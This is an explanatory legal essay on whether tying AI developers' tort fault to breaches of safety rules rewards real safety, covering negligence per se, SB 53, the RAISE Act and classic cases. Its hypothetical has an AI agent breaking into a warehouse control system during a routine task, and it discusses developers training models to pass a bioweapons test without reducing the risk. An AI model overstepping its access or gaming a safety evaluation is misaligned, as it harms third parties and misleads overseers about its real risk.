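# Whether tying AI fault to breach of safety rules rewards real safety or checkbox compliance

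## What fault means and how a safety rule can define it

When an artificial-intelligence (AI) system injures someone or damages property, the victim can sue the company that developed it under tort law, the body of rules on paying for wrongful harm. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case, though legislatures have added statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists among the purposes of tort law compensating injured people, deterring dangerous conduct and punishing those who wrongfully injure others.

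Most of these suits will depend on fault, meaning whether the developer took enough care. A jury can decide that from the facts of the accident, or a court can ask whether the developer followed a safety rule. A safety rule is a statute, regulation or officially recognized standard that sets out what a developer must do to reduce a risk. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same accident.

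### The four parts of a negligence claim

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Suppose a motorist glances at a phone and hits a cyclist. To recover money, the cyclist must show that each of four things is more likely than not to be true.

- **Duty.** The motorist owed the cyclist care. This is rarely in dispute, because nearly everyone owes reasonable care to people whom their activities put at risk.
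- **Breach.** The motorist fell short of that care by looking at the phone.
- **Causation.** The accident would not have happened but for the glance. If the cyclist swerved out so late that an attentive driver would have hit her too, the claim fails. The link must also be direct and foreseeable enough: the motorist does not pay for a burglary at the cyclist's empty house while she is in hospital.
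- **Damage.** The cyclist suffered an injury that the law recognizes, usually to body or property. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not committed negligence, as Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out. Courts often reject claims for lost profits alone.

A safety rule mainly affects the question of breach. Without such a rule, the jury asks what a reasonably prudent person would have done. This standard is objective, so a newly licensed teenager and a racing driver must meet the same one. Choi expects courts to treat AI developers similarly. Developers could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and following industry custom would not be enough if the whole industry were careless. But they would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few practitioners use yet.

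Lawyers and economists often write the idea of reasonable care as an inequality. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, uses *B* for the burden of a precaution and *PL* for the risk of harm that the precaution would remove (the probability of the harm times the size of the loss). Reasonable care requires the precaution when

*B* < *PL*.

For the motorist, *B* is the inconvenience of leaving the phone alone for a few minutes, and *PL* is a real chance of maiming someone. Juries seldom do the arithmetic, but the inequality shows what they are comparing and why more dangerous activities require more burdensome precautions.

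### Liability that does not depend on carelessness

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the standard examples, rubble from a neighbor's dynamite and a bite from a neighbor's pet tiger, and proposes similar treatment for the most advanced AI. Courts reserve the doctrine for "abnormally dangerous" activities. They consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think AI development could conceivably qualify, but add that courts are slow to add new activities.

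Product liability applies to commercial sellers of defective products. The injured person has to show that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury, but in principle does not have to show that the seller was careless. In practice, courts usually judge a product's design by weighing the costs and benefits of a safer alternative, which comes close to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

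It is unsettled whether an AI model is a "product". Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that no state court has clearly resolved the question for software. Even if every state treated AI models as products, product liability would not cover harm from models a developer runs only internally, stolen models, or many models released for free. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The definition of fault therefore matters a good deal.

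### Whose fault

Fault here means the developer's fault. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine states have enacted or considered laws that explicitly deny AI systems legal personhood, consciousness or moral status, and Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed theirs.

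Companies have tried to blame the software. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that did not exist, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) cites that ruling to support a bill that is now law. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm." The defendant may still argue that its own conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault.

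A court in a negligence case examines how people designed, tested, released and maintained the AI system. The company is liable for its employees' carelessness at work, just as a delivery firm is liable for its drivers' carelessness.

### What a broken rule proves, and what an obeyed one proves

In the motorist example, if state law forbids holding a phone at the wheel, the cyclist can point to a broken rule. How much that helps depends on how much weight state law gives the breach. A motorist who obeyed every traffic law will want to point to that too, and obedience can carry the same range of weights.

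| Weight | A broken safety rule | An obeyed safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive | The breach itself establishes lack of care | Obedience defeats the claim |
| Presumptive | The court assumes lack of care unless the defendant shows otherwise | The court assumes care unless the injured person shows otherwise |
| Evidence only | The jury weighs the breach along with everything else | The jury weighs the obedience along with everything else |

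When someone breaks a safety rule, most US states start from the top row, a doctrine called negligence per se. Its usual statement comes from the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of judge-made law, which treats someone who breaks a safety statute without excuse as negligent if the statute is designed to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. The cyclist must still prove causation and damage, but no longer has to persuade a jury that glancing at a phone is careless. A legislature can choose a weaker effect. Minnesota Statutes' *Interpretation and Effect* (2023) makes a breach of the state's traffic code "prima facie evidence of negligence only," which is enough to support a finding against the driver if the driver has no good answer.

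Obeying a safety rule usually counts for less than breaking one. A motorist who drives at the speed limit through thick fog may still be negligent. Most courts therefore treat compliance as some evidence of care but let the jury decide that reasonable care required more. Colorado gives compliance more weight in product cases. Geistfeld cites a Colorado statute that presumes a product is free of defects if it complied with federal or state safety law, which leaves the injured person to prove otherwise. Compliance becomes a full defense when a legislature makes it one by statute, or when a court accepts that rulemakers already settled the safety question before it. Federal law can also displace the state claim altogether, which lawyers call preemption.

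In American law, breaking a safety rule usually proves fault, but obeying it does not disprove fault, so the rule acts as a *floor*. A much-quoted comment in the Restatement's volume on products describes "a floor of safety below which product sellers fall only at their peril." Someone who obeys every rule still has a residual duty to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that, unless a legislature has decided otherwise, courts typically treat an AI developer's compliance as "necessary, but not sufficient" to escape liability.

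A safety rule is a *ceiling* when the law demands no more care than the rule does. A rule can be both a floor and a ceiling, so that breaking it establishes fault and obeying it excludes fault. The developer is then at fault only when it broke the rule. We can call this regime "breach-only fault." Critics worry most about this version of tying fault to safety rules.

Writers on federalism also use "floor" and "ceiling" to describe the relation between federal and state law. A federal floor lets states demand more safety but not accept less, while a federal ceiling forbids them to demand more. *Asymmetrical Regulation* (Buzbee 2007) associates floors with the aim of minimizing risk, and ceilings with concern about overly strict regulation. Buzbee (2009) adds that federal ceilings have been far less common. The two senses overlap in practice, because if a federal ceiling covers tort claims,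 an injured person cannot argue under state law that a compliant firm should have done more.

### A developer that passes both tests

An invented company, Larkfield, illustrates where these choices matter. Larkfield is about to release a model that can work as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer network with little supervision. Before release, a safety rule requires Larkfield to test whether the model gives serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and whether an outsider could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone with a copy run it. Larkfield runs both tests honestly and passes both.

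Three months later, a grocery chain asks the agent to find out why its deliveries are late. The agent traces the delays to a cold-storage warehouse and breaks into the warehouse's control system to read the loading schedule. The break-in shuts off the refrigeration, and $5 million worth of frozen food spoils. Nobody at Larkfield or the grocery chain intended this. The warehouse owner, who has never dealt with Larkfield, sues for negligence.

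The accident is a novel failure mode, meaning that it causes harm in a way the people who wrote the safety rule did not name or test for. Such an accident is plausible. In one hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user asks a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts to do it.

Suppose also that Larkfield could have run a third test, watching how the agent behaved when an ordinary office task ran into a locked system, and could have fixed what it found, all for $200,000. Suppose this would have cut the chance of such a loss from 10 percent to 2 percent. The precaution removes 8 percent of $5 million in expected harm:

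*B* = $200,000 < *PL* = 0.08 × $5,000,000 = $400,000.

Under the ordinary standard, Larkfield should have run the third test if it could have foreseen this kind of accident. If the safety rule is only a minimum, the warehouse owner can argue this to a jury, and Larkfield can cite the two passed tests as evidence in its defense. Under breach-only fault, the jury never hears that argument, and the warehouse owner bears the loss because Larkfield did what the rule required.

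### Two views of the same rule

There are good reasons to let the rule decide. Larkfield could have read it before release and known what to do. A court could have checked whether the company ran two tests, which is much easier than deciding how a reasonable developer tests an agent. Choi notes that long efforts to define reasonable software development have failed to produce agreement, and that the federal government's framework for managing AI risk acknowledges there is no consensus on how to measure such risks. Without a rule, a jury of laypeople would have to choose between rival experts after the event, and a jury in another state might choose differently. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, argued that regulators have specialized knowledge and can survey a whole field, while a judge and jury see one accident. It also warned that adding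 liability to regulation would discourage useful products.

Attaching liability to breach can also strengthen the rule itself, because a firm that skips a required test then risks paying damages as well as a fine. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is especially valuable where regulators have trouble detecting the omission. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis of AI liability, warns that an open-ended duty can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, because they fear being sued.

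The opposing worry is that a firm will learn to do only what is on the list. Regulators usually know less about a new model than its developer does, and they may take years to revise a rule. If the two tests alone determine fault, spending $200,000 on a third gives Larkfield no protection in court, though it might still protect the company's reputation or its customers.

The list may also fail to reduce the risks it does cover. A developer could train a model to refuse the particular questions in the biological-weapons test while leaving it just as helpful to someone who words the request differently. This is checkbox compliance, which means meeting the wording or the test of a safety rule without reducing the risk it was written for. Larkfield, by contrast, dealt properly with both risks on the list but did not look for one that was missing, so a better biological-weapons test would not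 have prevented the loss of the frozen food. A legislature that wants to tie fault to a safety rule has to consider both missing risks and tests that developers can pass without reducing the risk. It also has to consider that a vaguer duty might not have helped Larkfield work out what to test.

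## Deciding whether breaking a safety rule counts as fault

Larkfield obeyed its safety rule, but suppose it had skipped the biological-weapons test and released the model anyway. A man with no training then used the model to grow a pathogen that put forty people in the hospital. The victims would want to argue that the skipped test is enough to prove Larkfield failed to take reasonable care.

In most states, breaking a safety rule can count as fault through negligence per se. The judge must first find that the rule was definite enough to follow, that Larkfield broke it without a good excuse, and that it was meant to prevent this kind of accident and protect this class of victim. The judge then decides how much the breach proves.

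### A rule definite enough to break

Negligence per se lets a court adopt a legislature's decision about what care requires, so it applies only where the legislature has made that decision. If a law requires headlights after dark, a jury doesn't have to decide whether headlights are worth having. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, name headlight laws, building codes and bans on serving drunk customers as rules that courts routinely treat as setting the standard of care. But a general duty to keep a workplace safe leaves so much open that courts tend to use it only to inform their judgment.

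Broad duties are also circular. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, originally required developers to use "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm," in the text Counsel Stack reproduces. To find a breach, a jury would have to decide which safeguards were appropriate and which risks were unreasonable. The statute would have added almost nothing, because juries already decide this in ordinary negligence cases.

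When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected to its breadth for another reason, saying that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature replaced the text the following March. The new text omits the original's requirement that developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, a duty that a court could have applied easily.

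Larkfield's invented rule falls somewhere in between. A jury can tell whether the company ran a biological-weapons test at all, but would have more trouble deciding whether thirty questions typed in by an intern count as one. A rule that specified the number of questions, the expertise of the testers and the passing score would be much easier to enforce through negligence per se, but would go out of date sooner.

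### The breach and the excuse

The leading American case is *Martin v. Herzog*. One night in 1915, a car hit a couple's buggy in New York, killing the husband. The buggy had no lights, though a statute required them. The trial judge let the jurors treat the missing lights as some evidence of carelessness, and they put all the blame on the driver of the car. Cardozo (1920), writing for the state's highest court, held that this instruction was too weak. Leaving off the lights without an excuse was "negligence in itself," and a jury had no power to forgive it.

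The rule-breaker in *Martin* was the victim, which mattered because at the time a victim's own negligence defeated the whole claim. But Cardozo treated causation separately from negligence. The missing lights counted against the husband only if they contributed to the collision, and they would not have contributed if the other driver had already seen the buggy.

Nineteen years later, in *Tedla v. Ellman*, the same court had to decide what counts as an excuse. Anna Tedla and her brother were walking along Sunrise Highway on a Sunday evening when a passing car injured her and killed him (Lehman, 1939). They were on the right side of the road, although a state statute required pedestrians to walk on the left. According to Petersen's case summary, traffic that evening was heavy on the left and very light on the right. The court refused to read the statute as requiring people to walk into greater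 danger, so their breach did not make them negligent.

The Restatement's rule on negligence per se, in section 14, allows excuses, and section 15 lists five. One covers childhood, disability and physical incapacity, which will rarely help a company. A defendant can also show that it took reasonable care in trying to comply, that it neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the rule apply, or that the government presented the rule to the public confusingly. The last excuse, from *Tedla*, is that obeying the rule would have been more dangerous than breaking it. The list does not include the cost of complying or a whole industry's habit of ignoring the rule.

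An AI developer could plausibly need the *Tedla* excuse. A rule might forbid releasing a changed model until the company has repeated a week of tests. If the company then learns that its current model is giving users workable instructions for a nerve agent, shipping a fix the same day would break the rule but make people safer.

The excuse for reasonable efforts to comply is harder to limit. Suppose Larkfield did commission the biological-weapons test, but the outside laboratory's software failed to record half the dangerous answers. Larkfield would argue that it chose a competent laboratory and checked the work. The jury would then have to decide whether the company was careful, the question negligence per se was supposed to avoid.

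### What an unexcused breach proves

If Larkfield has no excuse and the test was a statutory requirement, a New York judge would tell the jury that skipping it was negligent, leaving only causation and damages to decide.

In California, section 669 of the Evidence Code creates a presumption of carelessness, which Larkfield could rebut by proving that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law might reasonably have done in its position. In Massachusetts, the broken rule is only evidence of carelessness, so a jury could weigh the skipped test against Larkfield's reasons and find that the company took enough care.

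The New York and California rules are more similar than they appear, because California's rebuttal resembles the excuse for reasonable efforts to comply. Massachusetts differs more from both, because its jurors may forgive a violation, a power Cardozo denied to jurors in New York.

The weight a court gives to a broken rule can depend as much on who issued the rule as on which state's law applies. Cardozo noted that New York courts gave less weight to breaches of local ordinances than to breaches of statutes, and later New York decisions have treated breaches of state agency regulations only as evidence of fault. Detailed rules for testing AI are more likely to come from an agency than from a legislature, since agencies can revise them faster. In New York, such rules would therefore carry less weight in court than a vaguer statute.

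A breach may also be no evidence of carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne*, a New York case from 1926, a patient sued a man who had treated her without a medical license. The trial judge told the jury that it could infer negligence from the missing license, but the state's highest court disagreed. It required a "logical connection between the proven neglect of statutory duty and the alleged negligence," in the passage that Hurwitz and Lu quote. An unlicensed practitioner breaks the law but may still treat a particular patient competently. New York's legislature later made unlicensed medical practice prima facie evidence of negligence, but the court's reasoning still applies elsewhere.

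That reasoning applies to much of AI regulation, which consists largely of filing and publishing. Hurwitz and Lu apply it to the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 40, a developer that follows officially recognized European standards is presumed to comply with the act's requirements. They suggest that a developer that ignored those standards but followed comparable ones from another jurisdiction might resemble a trained doctor who lacks the local license.

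### How courts have used industry standards

Hurwitz and Lu also looked at what courts do in practice. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability," along with the names of standards bodies. They read the results and kept 107 cases in which a standard mattered to the court's discussion. The cases concern products such as ladders, forklifts, power lines and bicycle helmets.

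They conclude that compliance is "almost never conclusive" and that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself to establish fault. In one case, the court let jurors hear about international machine-safety standards but would not tell them that violating one was automatically a breach of duty.

This can be reconciled with *Martin* because most of the standards in the sample are private documents that no legislature had made binding. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy*, a maritime case against a power company, the court treated the electrical industry's safety code and the company's internal standards as evidence, but the company's failure to follow a condition of its permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers supported a finding of negligence per se.

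Litigants often disputed whether the jury should hear about a standard at all. One court thought a workplace rule on training forklift operators was weak evidence that an operator had been careless, because the rule bound employers rather than operators. Another held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. Courts were more willing to allow later standards when the injured person used them only to show that a safer design had been feasible. AI developers can expect the same arguments, because people injured by a model released in 2026 will be tempted to cite a testing standard published in 2027.

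Hurwitz and Lu admit most of their survey's limits. The sample is not comprehensive, is too small for statistical analysis and contains only reported decisions, so it misses cases that settled quietly. They offer the survey as a set of recurring questions rather than a measure of how often each side wins. The search terms probably bias the sample too. A court that decided a case entirely on a broken traffic law would have no reason to mention an "industry standard," so the sample is better evidence about voluntary AI standards than about statutes.

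They also disclose that ChatGPT helped write the article. After they and a research assistant had summarized the cases, Hurwitz gave the model the summaries and an outline, asked it to look for further patterns, and had it draft the survey and the discussion of AI, which he then revised. He checked for fabrications partly by asking the model whether it was making anything up. The published text still contains small errors. For example, one footnote places *Saunders* in volume 615 of its law reports and another places it in volume 618. Human authors make such mistakes too, and the main finding agrees with the Restatement and older case law, but it is safer to look up any particular case before relying on it.

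### The California and New York statutes

Two states have written safety rules specifically for developers of the most advanced AI models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027, so developers cannot breach it yet. Both laws apply their main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

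Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework, its own plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects the model's weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about how it manages these risks.

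| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail," how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
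| Who can seek that penalty | Attorney General only | Attorney General |
| Private suits by accident victims | No clause creating or barring them | The act creates no private right of action |
| Claims under other law | Preserved | Preserved |

Neither statute sets a level of danger above which a company may not release its model or prescribes a test, and both leave outside evaluation optional. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, notes that earlier versions of both bills required outside evaluators but the final ones do not, while Illinois has approved a bill that makes outside evaluation mandatory. A duty to hire an evaluator would suit negligence per se quite well, since whether a company hired one is a yes-or-no question.

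The penalties are small for companies of this size. California lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was pending, according to the California State Assembly, and $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company it can apply to. Damages for a serious accident could far exceed the fine, so it matters whether victims can use a breach in court.

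New York's clause on private suits does not stop victims from suing for negligence. The New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) provides only that the act creates no private right of action, meaning a right to sue that comes from the statute itself, and a neighboring section preserves every remedy that existed before. Negligence per se needs no such right, because the victim brings an ordinary negligence claim and uses the statute to show lack of care. Whether victims can treat a breach of the act as conclusive proof of lack of care is less certain, since the absence of a private right is one of the features that Hurwitz and Lu associate with statutes that merely inform a court's judgment. California's statute limits who may seek the civil penalty and leaves the rest to general law, including the section 669 presumption.

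Many claims based on breaches of these laws would also fail for the reasons in *Brown* and *Martin*. A company that left the list of supported languages out of its report would have broken SB 53 without endangering anybody. Late reporting is more serious, but often it would not have caused the injury. If a California developer discovers a critical incident on March 1 and reports it on March 20, the delay cannot have caused an injury on March 4. It might have caused one on March 18, if a timely report would have led to a warning. The duty most likely to matter in court is the duty to comply with the safety framework, which the company writes itself.

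### Promises that a developer writes for itself

Suppose Larkfield's published framework had promised that, before releasing any agent, the company would test it on 200 ordinary office tasks involving a locked system and fix any tendency to break in. Larkfield ran 120 of them and released the agent, which then broke into the warehouse's controls. Assuming for now that the framework duties cover a loss of this size, can the warehouse owner call the incomplete testing negligence per se?

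The argument for it is that both statutes require the company to comply with its framework and make noncompliance punishable, so breaking a promise in the framework breaks the statute. The permit in *Saunders* was similar because the law gave force to conditions in another document. A promise of 200 tasks is also as definite as a law requiring headlights.

The argument against it seems stronger. Under the doctrine, courts give up their own judgment about care because a legislature has already exercised its judgment. Neither California's legislature nor New York's decided that 200 tasks were needed. Larkfield chose that number itself, whereas an official set the permit's conditions. Courts usually treat a company's internal policies as evidence, as the court did with the power company's in *Saunders*. Under section 669.1 of California's Evidence Code, a public agency's staff manual does not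 trigger the presumption unless the agency has formally adopted it as a regulation. That section does not cover private companies, and no statute orders anyone to obey a staff manual, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Giving a breach conclusive weight would also make courts treat similar companies very differently. Suppose a competitor's framework promised only to "assess agentic risks as appropriate," and the competitor ran no office tasks. If its agent caused the same damage, nobody could show that it had broken a promise. Larkfield would be worse off in court despite running 120 more tests, so a lawyer would advise it to rewrite its framework in vaguer terms.

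Treating the broken promise as evidence reduces this penalty for precision but does not remove it, because jurors would still hear that Larkfield stopped 80 tasks short of its own target. The problem also arises outside tort law, where a company can avoid a fine by promising less. California can already fine a company for departing from its framework, and New York will be able to once the RAISE Act takes effect.

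The statutes contain some checks on vagueness. New York requires detail, so its Attorney General can argue that "as appropriate" is not a compliant framework, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act. California requires a company to describe its approach but doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. Both states let a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Publicity may discourage a company from weakening its framework when doing so would be embarrassing, but it does little about promises that were empty from the start.

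The residual duty of care is a more important check. If ordinary negligence law still applies, the competitor's vague promise protects it only from an accusation of breach. The warehouse owner can still argue that a reasonable developer would have tested the agent on office tasks, and can use Larkfield's framework to show that such testing was feasible. The California Legislature seems to have expected a check of this kind, because its findings say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care," in addition to the transparency that SB 53 requires. If only a breach counted as fault, the owner could not argue that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. A company that promised nothing definite could then hardly ever be at fault, which makes self-written frameworks an especially poor basis for such a regime.

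### When the AI system itself breaks the law

The discussion so far has been about companies that break safety rules. An AI system can also do something that would be illegal if a person did it. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Traffic codes are among the most specific safety rules, but lawmakers wrote them for human drivers.

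A legislature can name a substitute for the human driver. A 2017 Texas statute made the owner of an automated driving system the vehicle's operator under traffic law. Since July 2026, California has let police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car commits a violation. Naming the company as operator gives an injured pedestrian a route to negligence per se, because if the car ran a red light, the company is treated as having run it. Otherwise, the pedestrian has to show that the company was careless in designing or testing the software, or that the car was a defective product.

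The substitution makes liability much stricter. A human driver who runs a red light has usually been careless at that moment. A company may have tested its software over millions of miles and still have a car that misreads one signal in strong sunlight. If the breach alone proves fault, the company pays however good its testing was. It would plead the excuse that it took reasonable care to comply, and if the court accepted that, the trial would again be about testing. Courts will have to decide how much of that excuse to allow a company that never drives the car.

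The excuse from *Tedla* should also apply to driverless cars, which may have to cross a solid line to get around a fallen cyclist. A human driver makes that choice in an instant, but a company may have to decide in advance how readily its cars will break the rule, and a jury can later examine that decision at length. A company that feared automatic liability might program the car to obey the traffic code by stopping and waiting in a dangerous place.

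When a human is still supposed to be driving, that person's violation does not necessarily protect the company. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an inattentive driver using Autopilot went through a stop sign. The judge let Tesla cite an engineering standard to show that the system required a person's full attention, but the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million in August 2025.

No law like the Texas statute covers Larkfield's agent. Breaking into the warehouse's computers would be a crime for a person, but the main federal hacking law applies to someone who accesses a computer intentionally, and nobody at Larkfield intended the break-in. SB 53 refers to AI conduct that would have been a crime if a human had done it, but only in defining catastrophic risk. Unless a legislature makes developers answerable for their agents' violations, as Texas did for cars, the warehouse owner has to prove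 what Larkfield's own people failed to do.

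## Deciding which harms the rule covers

Suppose Larkfield's two imagined accidents were combined, so that the company skipped the required biological-weapons test and released its agent, which then broke into the warehouse's control system and spoiled the frozen food. Larkfield has broken a safety rule without an excuse, and the warehouse owner has lost $5 million. But a biology test has nothing to do with refrigeration. If the owner could use the skipped test to prove fault, Larkfield would pay for the spoiled food because it had made a different kind of mistake.

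Negligence per se prevents this by limiting the rule's scope. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the rule must be designed to protect people like the victim from the type of accident that occurred. A rule that requires testing an AI for biological-weapons risks protects the public, including warehouse owners, but it isn't designed to prevent spoiled food.

### The sheep that went overboard

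Law students usually learn the type-of-accident test from an English case, *Gorris v. Scott*. Scott, a shipowner, had agreed to carry sheep across the North Sea. An order under the Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act 1869 required shipowners to divide the animals' quarters into pens with set dimensions and a particular kind of floor, according to LawTeacher's *Gorris v Scott* (2019). Scott did not provide the pens, and the sea washed some of the sheep overboard.

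When the owners of the sheep sued, the judges assumed that their account was true, including that pens would have saved the sheep, and decided only whether those facts gave the owners a claim. They ruled that they did not. In the law publisher ICLR's extract from the judgment of April 22, 1874, Chief Baron Kelly said the act was passed "merely for sanitary purposes," to stop infected animals from giving disease to others. He added that the case would have been different if the sheep had caught a disease because there were no pens.

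Scott's breach of the rule caused the sheep to drown, but Parliament had decided only that the danger of disease justified the cost of pens. It had not considered whether the danger of rough seas did too. English lawyers treat *Gorris* as a case about breach of statutory duty, a separate claim from negligence. American courts use the same reasoning in negligence per se, because they cannot adopt a decision that the legislature never made.

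### Who the rule protects

Courts also have trouble with the class-of-person test, though it sounds easier. Porat (2009), in *Expanding Liability for Negligence Per Se*, compares two Georgia cases about drivers who broke the speed limit in a school zone. In 1950 the state's court of appeals held that the lower limit protected children and others on their way to or from school, which left out the 35-year-old woman the driver had injured. Three years later, in a case about a passenger sitting in a trolley at a stop, the same court held that school-zone limits protected everyone using the road.

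California's highest court also took a broad view in *Porter v. Montgomery Ward* (1957). A woman had fallen on a department store staircase that lacked the center handrail required by a state industrial safety order. The store argued that such orders protected only workers, and she was a customer. The court held that the orders protected the public as well.

For AI, the class of person will matter most when a legislature writes a rule for a particular group, such as children. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a company to remind a user every three hours to take a break if it knows the user is a minor. An adult who was harmed after nine hours without a reminder would be in much the same position as the woman in the 1950 case. Rules about catastrophic risks protect nearly everybody, so disputes about them will mostly concern the type of accident.

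### How generally to describe the purpose

The result in *Gorris* depends on how the judge describes the purpose of the pens. The drowned sheep fall outside the rule if the pens were there to prevent disease in transit, but inside it if they were there to prevent the loss of animals in transit. There is some case for the second description, since a farmer whose sheep die on a ship loses them whether the cause is disease or drowning. The act also let the government make orders to spare animals unnecessary suffering on the voyage, which seems to cover drowning. Kelly read that purpose, along with the others on the list, as aimed at disease.

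A judge could describe the statute's purpose even more broadly or more narrowly. "Protecting farmers' property" would cover sheep stolen at the dock, while "preventing foot-and-mouth disease" would exclude sheep that died of something else. The two scope tests provide no way to choose between these descriptions, so judges usually look to the statute's words, history and structure (how its parts fit together).

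These can point in different directions, as they did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kernan v. American Dredging Co.* (1958). In 1952, a tug was towing a scow, a flat-bottomed barge, up the Schuylkill River in Philadelphia. The scow carried an open-flame kerosene lamp no more than three feet above the water, though a Coast Guard rule required at least eight. The flame lit vapor from oil floating on the river, which it would not have done at eight feet, and the fire killed a seaman on the tug.

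- **Words.** Congress had let the Coast Guard make whatever rules about lights it thought "necessary for safety," a phrase broad enough to cover fires.
- **History.** The 1897 act that gave it this power was meant to codify the navigation rules for inland waters and bring them closer to the international rules for preventing collisions.
- **Structure.** The same rule required a light that was unbroken all around the horizon and visible from five miles away on a clear night. Those details help other boats see the scow but do nothing to prevent a fire.

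The trial judge concluded that the rule was about collisions only and rejected the family's claim. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the type-of-accident test does not apply when a seaman's family sues his employer under the Jones Act, the federal law that gives seamen the same rights as injured railroad workers. It did not find that the rule had a broader purpose. The Court had already refused to apply the test in railroad cases. In one, a locomotive fireman had developed silicosis, a lung disease, from dust that he blamed on faulty sanding equipment. He could rely on the rule requiring railroads to maintain that equipment, even though its purpose was to give the wheels traction. The justices reasoned that Congress wanted generous compensation for workers who faced industrial dangers every day and could do little to protect themselves.

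*Kernan* is therefore an exception for certain workers, and courts still apply the test in ordinary tort cases. A legislature could follow that approach for people injured by AI by making a developer liable for any injury that its breach caused, whatever the purpose of the rule. The warehouse owner would then have to prove only that the biology test would have prevented the break-in. The biology test would not have revealed the problem, but the owner could argue that it would have delayed the release by a week, past the day the grocery chain asked its question.

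### Whether the breach raised the risk

Few people would want liability to depend on that sort of coincidence. Porat gives a similar example of a driver who speeds for a mile, slows to the legal limit, and then hits a pedestrian who steps out too late for anyone to stop. If the driver had obeyed the limit all along, the car would have been somewhere else at that moment. The speeding caused the accident in a literal sense, but earlier speeding does not make a car traveling at the legal limit any more likely to hit someone.

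Porat would base most of the doctrine on whether breaking a safety rule raised a foreseeable risk to people like the victim. If it did, and that risk came about, there should be a strong initial case for liability. The judge would focus more on what the precaution actually does than on what legislators intended. This approach explains many decisions that courts have based on a rule's purpose. In *Rauh v. Jensen*, a 1973 Montana case, a motorcyclist swerved to avoid one car and hit another that was illegally parked beside a fire hydrant. The court said that the parking rule existed to give firefighters access. Porat would reject the claim more simply, because drivers are no more likely to hit a car beside a hydrant than a car parked anywhere else.

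The warehouse owner would lose under this approach too, since skipping a biology test does not make an agent more likely to break into computers. The sheep owners would probably have won, because pens help keep animals on a ship. Porat accepts that the harm must still be foreseeable and that a legislature may deliberately restrict who can recover. Most American courts, however, still ask about the rule's purpose.

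Ordinary negligence has its own limit on scope. Section 29 of the Restatement confines liability to harm that results from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (reproduced for defense lawyers in Reynolds and Scales, 2010, *New Duty and Causation Analysis*). The usual illustration is a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. If the child drops it on her foot and breaks a toe, the hunter is not liable, because the danger of handing over a loaded gun is that someone will fire it. In a 2014 decision excerpted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, the Supreme Court cited section 29 when it explained that limits of this kind exclude harm better described as "mere fortuity."

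*A Rationale of Negligence Per Se*, an old note in the *Indiana Law Journal*, treats the two limits as versions of the same idea. In ordinary negligence, people pay only for foreseeable harm to foreseeable victims. When someone breaks a statute, the statute's purpose sets similar boundaries. Under section 29, a jury can consider any risk that should have worried a careful developer, including one that no legislator had heard of. Negligence per se covers only the risks the rule was written to prevent. This difference matters in practice for AI because a novel failure mode will often fall outside the rule.

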